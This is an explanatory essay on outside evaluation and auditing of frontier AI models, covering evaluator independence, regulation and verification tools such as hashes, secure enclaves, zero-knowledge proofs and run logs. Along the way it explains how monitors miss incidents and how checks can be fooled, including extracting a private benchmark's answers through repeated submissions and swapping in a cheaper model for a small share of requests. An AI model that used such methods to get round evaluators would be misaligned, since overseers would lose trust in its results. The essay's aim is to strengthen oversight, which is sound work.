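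A team of six can estimate how often a common failure occurs by checking a random sample, but it will struggle with rare ones. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a serious incident and the team carefully reads 500 at random, it has a 39% chance of finding at least one. With 5,000 transcripts the chance is over 99%, but a team of six doesn't have time to read that many closely.

Filtering transcripts with a monitor can make incidents easier to find. If one in 50 of the transcripts it flags contains an incident, reading 500 of them will almost certainly turn one up. But this will only find the kinds of incident that the monitor detects. An evaluator that wants to know what the developer's monitor misses therefore needs its own way of choosing transcripts, and probably a random sample as well.

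People at METR have argued that outside evaluation is limited more by developers' willingness to share access than by METR's own capacity. More staff would help METR review what developers share, but wouldn't give it access to files they withhold. People at METR have also warned the public not to assume that METR officially oversees all the developers and would raise the alarm about anything serious.

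### Goodwill and money

Every arrangement described so far is voluntary, and a developer that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations and notes whether the developer took part. Three evaluations from the first half of 2025 had no company involvement, and all three covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which people can download and run. An evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access.

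METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts access and free tokens from developers. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. Making payment independent of results removes the most direct financial pressure, but the prospect of future work can still create pressure. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects the work to continue for four more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, publishing it costs the evaluator an expected $2.4 million (0.3 × 4 × $2 million), even if the fee for the report itself is guaranteed. An unpaid evaluator has no such income to lose, but it may lose the access its work and reputation depend on.

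Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Its work with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is harder to judge by that standard. Accenture is a commercial partner of Anthropic and trains large numbers of its staff to use Claude. In its favour, Accenture is too large to depend on one client's evaluation work, and it can supply more people than a nonprofit can. But it also sells services based on Claude, so it benefits when customers trust Claude, which is a conflict of interest even without financial dependence.

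Goodfire has a different potential conflict. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might accept such an offer later has more to lose from publishing a damaging report than METR does.

Many people who work on AI safety, at both evaluators and developers, have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, for example, earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, long one of the field's main funders. A critic might also fear that this shared background will lead evaluators to exaggerate danger or be lenient towards people they know.

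They may also all overlook the same subjects. OpenAI's first four agreements cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but not, for example, the company's statistics on users in distress, which outsiders also can't check.

One reply is that people outside this community have shown less interest in tests for deception or loss of control, so excluding its members would exclude much of the expertise. METR's findings also don't consistently favour one side. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low but disputed whether they were below the warning threshold. Readers who distrust an evaluator's outlook can give more weight to the parts of its report that others can check, such as a count of transcripts, and less to its overall judgement of risk. Using a wider range of evaluators would also help, but organisations outside the movement may have commercial ties instead,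 as in the Accenture case.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An evaluator with good access and full publication rights can still change nothing. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of what happened after outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

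The researchers classified a minority of the findings, 211, as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. There was some public policy response in 40 of the 211 cases, but only one of those involved binding action.

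A response counted only if it was a concrete step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company said publicly that it was responding to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings with no counted response, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, rather than 14%. The study can't show which figure is closer to the truth, but it does show that outsiders usually can't find out whether a company acted.

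Companies can choose to report how they responded to outside reviewers. While preparing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method for estimating the worst someone could do by retraining them. OpenAI changed the method in response. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can judge its reasons.

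Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. A minimal version might require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing within 60 days, even if only to disagree, and to let the evaluator check any repair.

### Audit duties and independent funding

The European Union has the strongest existing power to require outside evaluation. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it requested from the developer isn't enough. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement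 powers began in August 2026. The developer can't choose the experts or make them sign its usual contract, although the law protects trade secrets.

The EU's code of practice also calls for developers that sign it to use independent outside evaluators for the most powerful models. A developer is exempt if it has shown that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could apply often while so few organisations can do the work.

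Illinois's SB 315 concerns a duty on developers to undergo audits, while a registry in California would help people find auditors and see who is qualified. Neither guarantees a good audit. A developer could satisfy a loosely written duty by hiring a friendly auditor from the registry for a week, giving it a few documents and publishing a one-page summary. The law would also have to set rules for auditors' access, time and selection, and for publishing their findings.

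The White House accord of September 2026 includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is voluntary but has had some effect, since OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. But the pledge is so general that agreements as different as METR's with Anthropic and Goodfire's with OpenAI may both satisfy it.

Courts can obtain evidence that voluntary evaluators can't. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, including the Hugging Face breach. In such a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over internal messages and its employees to testify under oath. The process is slow, though, and usually begins after something has gone wrong.

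Another proposal is for governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers against agreed safety goals. In some versions, a developer that passes gets some protection in lawsuits. That gives developers a reason to take part, but also a reason to pick the most lenient verifier if they can choose. The government would have to inspect the verifiers and withdraw licences from those that pass unsafe developers.

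With a common fund, an evaluator's income would no longer depend on the developer's approval. Developers would pay into the fund under a fixed rule, and a public body would choose and pay the evaluators. A levy of 0.1% on a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million a year, enough for a team far larger than six. The public body could assign evaluators at random and have a second team repeat part of each assessment, as in Gujarat. Because only a few organisations are qualified, random assignment would at first draw from the same few, some of which already work for the developer. But the developer could no longer end an evaluator's funding by not inviting it back.

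## Technical ways to verify a result the developer produced

An outside evaluator, no matter who pays it, usually tests a model that the developer supplies and runs. It can't tell from the model's answers whether customers will get the same version. Readers of a system card have even less evidence, since they see only the score. Cryptographic and statistical checks can replace some of the trust that both groups place in the developer, often without revealing the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds).

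### Fixing the plan and the model in advance

The simplest check is to register the test plan in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. Before a test, the developer records the model, questions, harness and token budget it will use, the number of attempts the model gets and the scoring method. It also states a decision rule, such as the score at which it would add safeguards. A registry then timestamps the plan.

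The plan should also include small rules, such as how to count cheating. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending only on that rule. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives two other examples. An evaluator that combines several scores into one must declare the weights before scoring, and a contamination rate of 0.40 or more voids the benchmark.

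Registration takes little beyond staff time, but it shows only that the plan was written before the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that give some people access to AI and others none, warns that registration is weak protection unless researchers also disclose the outcomes. Readers can work out from a register how many results are missing, but not what they were. A plan can also hinder good testing. If staff find a better harness halfway through a weapons test, they should use it and report both results.

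A developer can commit to a specific model version by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash. Hashing even a very large model takes little computation, and anyone can repeat the calculation if the model is downloadable. If Chatbot Arena had held a hash of the Llama 4 Maverick weights it tested, comparing it with a hash of the public download would have immediately shown that the weights differed. If a model is closed, only someone who has the weights, such as an embedded evaluator, can check the hash.

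A hash of the weights doesn't cover the harness, the hidden instructions or the computing budget. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 could both have been reported with the same hash, so the developer needs to commit to those settings as well.

Hashes also work for plans that are too dangerous to publish. The developer publishes the hash of a weapons-test plan now and shows the plan to a government institute later. It should add random text to the plan before hashing it, or outsiders could guess a short plan and check their guess against the hash. But a developer could publish hashes of 20 different plans and later reveal only the one that worked out well, so somebody has to count how many hashes it publishes.

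### How a held-out set wears out

The owner of a test can also hash its questions. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, suggest that a company or regulator could keep a benchmark private and publish only its hash. Readers would then know that two models were tested on the same questions.

Secrecy doesn't keep such a set useful forever, because each score the developer receives contains a little information about the answers. Suppose a held-out set has 400 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits answers chosen by coin flips. Whenever a submission scores below 50%, the developer reverses all its answers. It then takes a majority vote across the submissions for each question. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the combined answers will have an accuracy of about:

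Φ(0.8 × √(*k*/*n*))

Φ is the bell-curve probability used in the earlier leaderboard calculation. Accuracy is about 66% after 100 submissions and about 79% after 400, even though nobody has read any of the questions. A serious developer wouldn't do this, but a developer that keeps the training changes that raise its held-out score is doing something similar, more slowly.

After only four submissions, the trick gives about 53%. The owner of the set can therefore protect it by limiting submissions, reporting rounded scores or replacing the questions. New questions are expensive to write, and a private set gets fewer corrections from outsiders, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

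The questions can also leak during the test. To test a closed model, the evaluator normally sends them to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. The developer won't send the model's weights to the evaluator.

### Running the test in secure hardware

Some processors have an enclave, a sealed environment whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one as neutral ground for the two sides:

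1. The enclave starts from public software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of which software it loaded, using a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The developer and the auditor check this signature. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result.
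4. The chip signs a record that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The record goes into a public log.

A customer can later use the model in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the record. So the method can show both that a particular model got a particular result and that the customer is using that model.

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, in an enclave on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), so it produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. They report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but their prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the cost ratio for ordinary processors without the enclave.

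Newer hardware adds much less overhead. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100, a GPU with secure features, in which the protection reduced throughput by 2.9% when the GPU handled 64 requests at a time and by 15.4% when it handled one. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that such GPUs could not yet run one protected model across several chips, as the largest models require. Song adds that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

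Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on the GPU with a different context size. An enclave can certify that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

Everyone must also trust the chip's vendor, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. The two sides could run the test on several vendors' hardware and compare the results. This would make a false result harder to produce, but the weights and questions would be only as safe as the weakest enclave.

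### Proving a score without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip vendor. It lets a developer prove to anyone that a calculation gave a certain result while keeping the model's weights secret. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights as a hash does. It then rewrites the model's computation as a very long list of equations between whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value. Random challenges combine these equations into a few checks. Because the developer committed to the values before it knew the challenges, a wrong value will almost certainly make a check fail.

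South and colleagues applied this to test scores. Their system makes a proof for each answer and ties every proof to the same hash of the model's weights. The developer can publish all the proofs, which reveals the answers, or add one that reveals only the score. After release, a customer could pick any reply and ask the developer to prove that the same model produced it.

Their largest language model was very small. Systems have since improved greatly. The evidence is Solberg's comparison in *Sable* (2026) and a figure for an earlier system, VerInf, in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

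| System | Largest language model timed | Work proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 46 minutes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 3.7 minutes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 1.5 minutes |

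The systems ran on different hardware and proved slightly different things, so their times are only roughly comparable. Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model, which may be larger than Maverick.

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing, and about 94 times as much at the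 heaviest load.

That is practical for a multiple-choice benchmark. If each of MMLU's 14,042 questions filled a 1,024-token prompt, one GPU could prove the answers in about 36 hours. Checking the proofs one after another would take about 66 hours, and they would fill 264 GB. At the same proving speed, one run of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise at its limit of 100 million tokens would take more than ten days, but FlashProve currently can't prove a run that long because it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context. This method therefore can't yet verify results from the tests that matter most for dangerous abilities.

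The proved model also differs from the one customers use. FlashProve proves a version that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token, whereas commercial models use rounded decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version at every token. The two versions could still be similar in ability. According to Solberg, their preferred tokens differ at 7% to 9% of positions. Even at 7%, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match completely if the differences were independent.

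Results from Solberg's own system, Sable, suggest that this can have little effect on a score. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, yet it scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on GSM8K, compared with 88.6%. A developer that publishes a proved score should therefore also report how far the proved version differs from the product.

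Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. With one proof per question, the total would pass that number during a second run of MMLU. The system is meant for open models, where proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6 cents.

Proving only part of the calculation is faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those on one path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM takes 388 seconds. But the developer also has to reveal the weights on that path, and most of the calculation goes unchecked.

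Checking a random sample usually catches large changes but rarely catches small ones. Song describes a system called SLP that proved 5 of the 163 blocks of Llama-2-70B in 21 minutes, three of them sampled from the model's interior. Three random samples would miss the change one time in eight if the developer had altered half of the blocks, and almost every time if it had altered only one.

The developer must not control which blocks are sampled. If it derives the random choice from its own data, it can keep changing an irrelevant detail and redrawing until the sample misses the altered blocks. Song, an independent researcher, proposes a design that takes 105 samples from each of three groups to account for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. The design has not been peer reviewed, and its default guarantee covers only replies in which at least half of the computation, or at least half of the tokens, breaks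 the rules.

No commercial model comes with such proofs yet. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says neither Anthropic nor any other developer plans to use FlashProve.

### Comparing the public model with the tested one

A developer could test an expensive model and then sell a cheaper one under the same name. Without hashes or proofs, an evaluator can still look for this by sending both models the same requests many times and comparing the answers statistically. The evaluator pays only for the requests, but must have saved answers from the tested model.

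A complete swap is fairly easy to detect. Suppose the tested model gives a particular answer 70% of the time and the substitute gives it 50% of the time. With 200 replies, chance would typically shift the result by only about 3 points, so a gap of 20 points would be obvious. But if the developer used the substitute for only one request in ten, the gap would shrink to 2 points, and the evaluator would need about 100 times as many replies to be equally sure. According to Song, one well-known test of this kind fails when 20% or fewer of the requests are swapped.

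A match means only that the evaluator found no difference on the requests it tried. Developers update their models for ordinary reasons, so a mismatch doesn't prove deception.

An embedded evaluator that has the weights could check runs that are far too long for a zero-knowledge proof. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) describes a way to store a compact fingerprint of a model's internal activity as it runs. The checker puts the same text through the model and compares the fingerprints. This is faster than the original run because the checker can process the whole text at once instead of generating it token by token. In the paper's experiments, the method raised no false alarms and missed no changes. It needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so the fingerprints for a 100-million-token exercise would take about 0.8 GB.

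### Re-running a random sample

An auditor can also repeat some of the developer's tests. If 5% of the published results are false and the auditor checks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The total number of results hardly affects the auditor's chance of catching a false one if that total is large. If the developer published only 100 results, of which five were false, the chance would rise to 99%. But if just one was false, the chance would be only 60%. An auditor should therefore always repeat the results that determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and pick the others at random.

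The 95% figure holds only if a false result always fails the re-run, and even honest results vary by chance. If two honest runs typically differ by 2 points and the auditor treats a gap of more than 4 as a failure, about three of 60 honest results will fail. Raising the limit to 6 points removes nearly all of these false alarms. But a score the developer had inflated by 4 points would then fail only about one time in six, and the auditor would have about a 38% chance of catching at least one such score among the 60. Random re-runs are good at finding large distortions, but the auditor has to run each test several times to find small ones.

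Re-runs cost roughly as much as the original tests, and the developer has to keep the exact model version and harness. Re-runs also repeat the developer's choices of method, which can affect the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites social science research in which other analysts applied different but defensible methods to the same data. These analysts reached the same broad conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, but closely matched its estimate only 34% of the time. An auditor could learn more by repeating some tests exactly and running others with a different reasonable harness.

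### What a log of every run would add

These methods start from a result that the developer chose to report. They can show that the run took place as described, but not that the test was strong. South and colleagues concede that a proved evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and a weapons test that used weak prompts would pass every check above. The methods also cannot show that the developer disclosed its other runs, or that the model would behave in ordinary use as it did in the test.

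A complete log would solve the problem of undisclosed runs. Each entry would record the model's hash, the test, the settings, the result and the hash of the previous entry. Changing or deleting an entry would change every later hash, so outsiders who had saved a recent hash would notice. The developer could show the entries to an auditor and publish only the hashes and the number of runs behind each reported score. Readers could then correct for a score that was the best of, say, 27 runs.

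The log of test runs would help only partly with weak tests. An auditor could see that a model had one attempt and a small budget, or that its score was still rising at the limit, but would have to run a stronger test to find out what the model can do. The log would not help at all with a model that behaves differently in use than in tests.

Making a log tamper-evident is easier than making it complete, because a run that nobody records leaves no gap in the chain of hashes. Schnabl and colleagues' design produces a record only after the test finishes, so an interrupted run might leave none. An enclave could instead add a log entry before it unlocks the questions. For tests run outside enclaves, an auditor could pick test jobs at random from the developer's cluster records and check whether each one is in the log.
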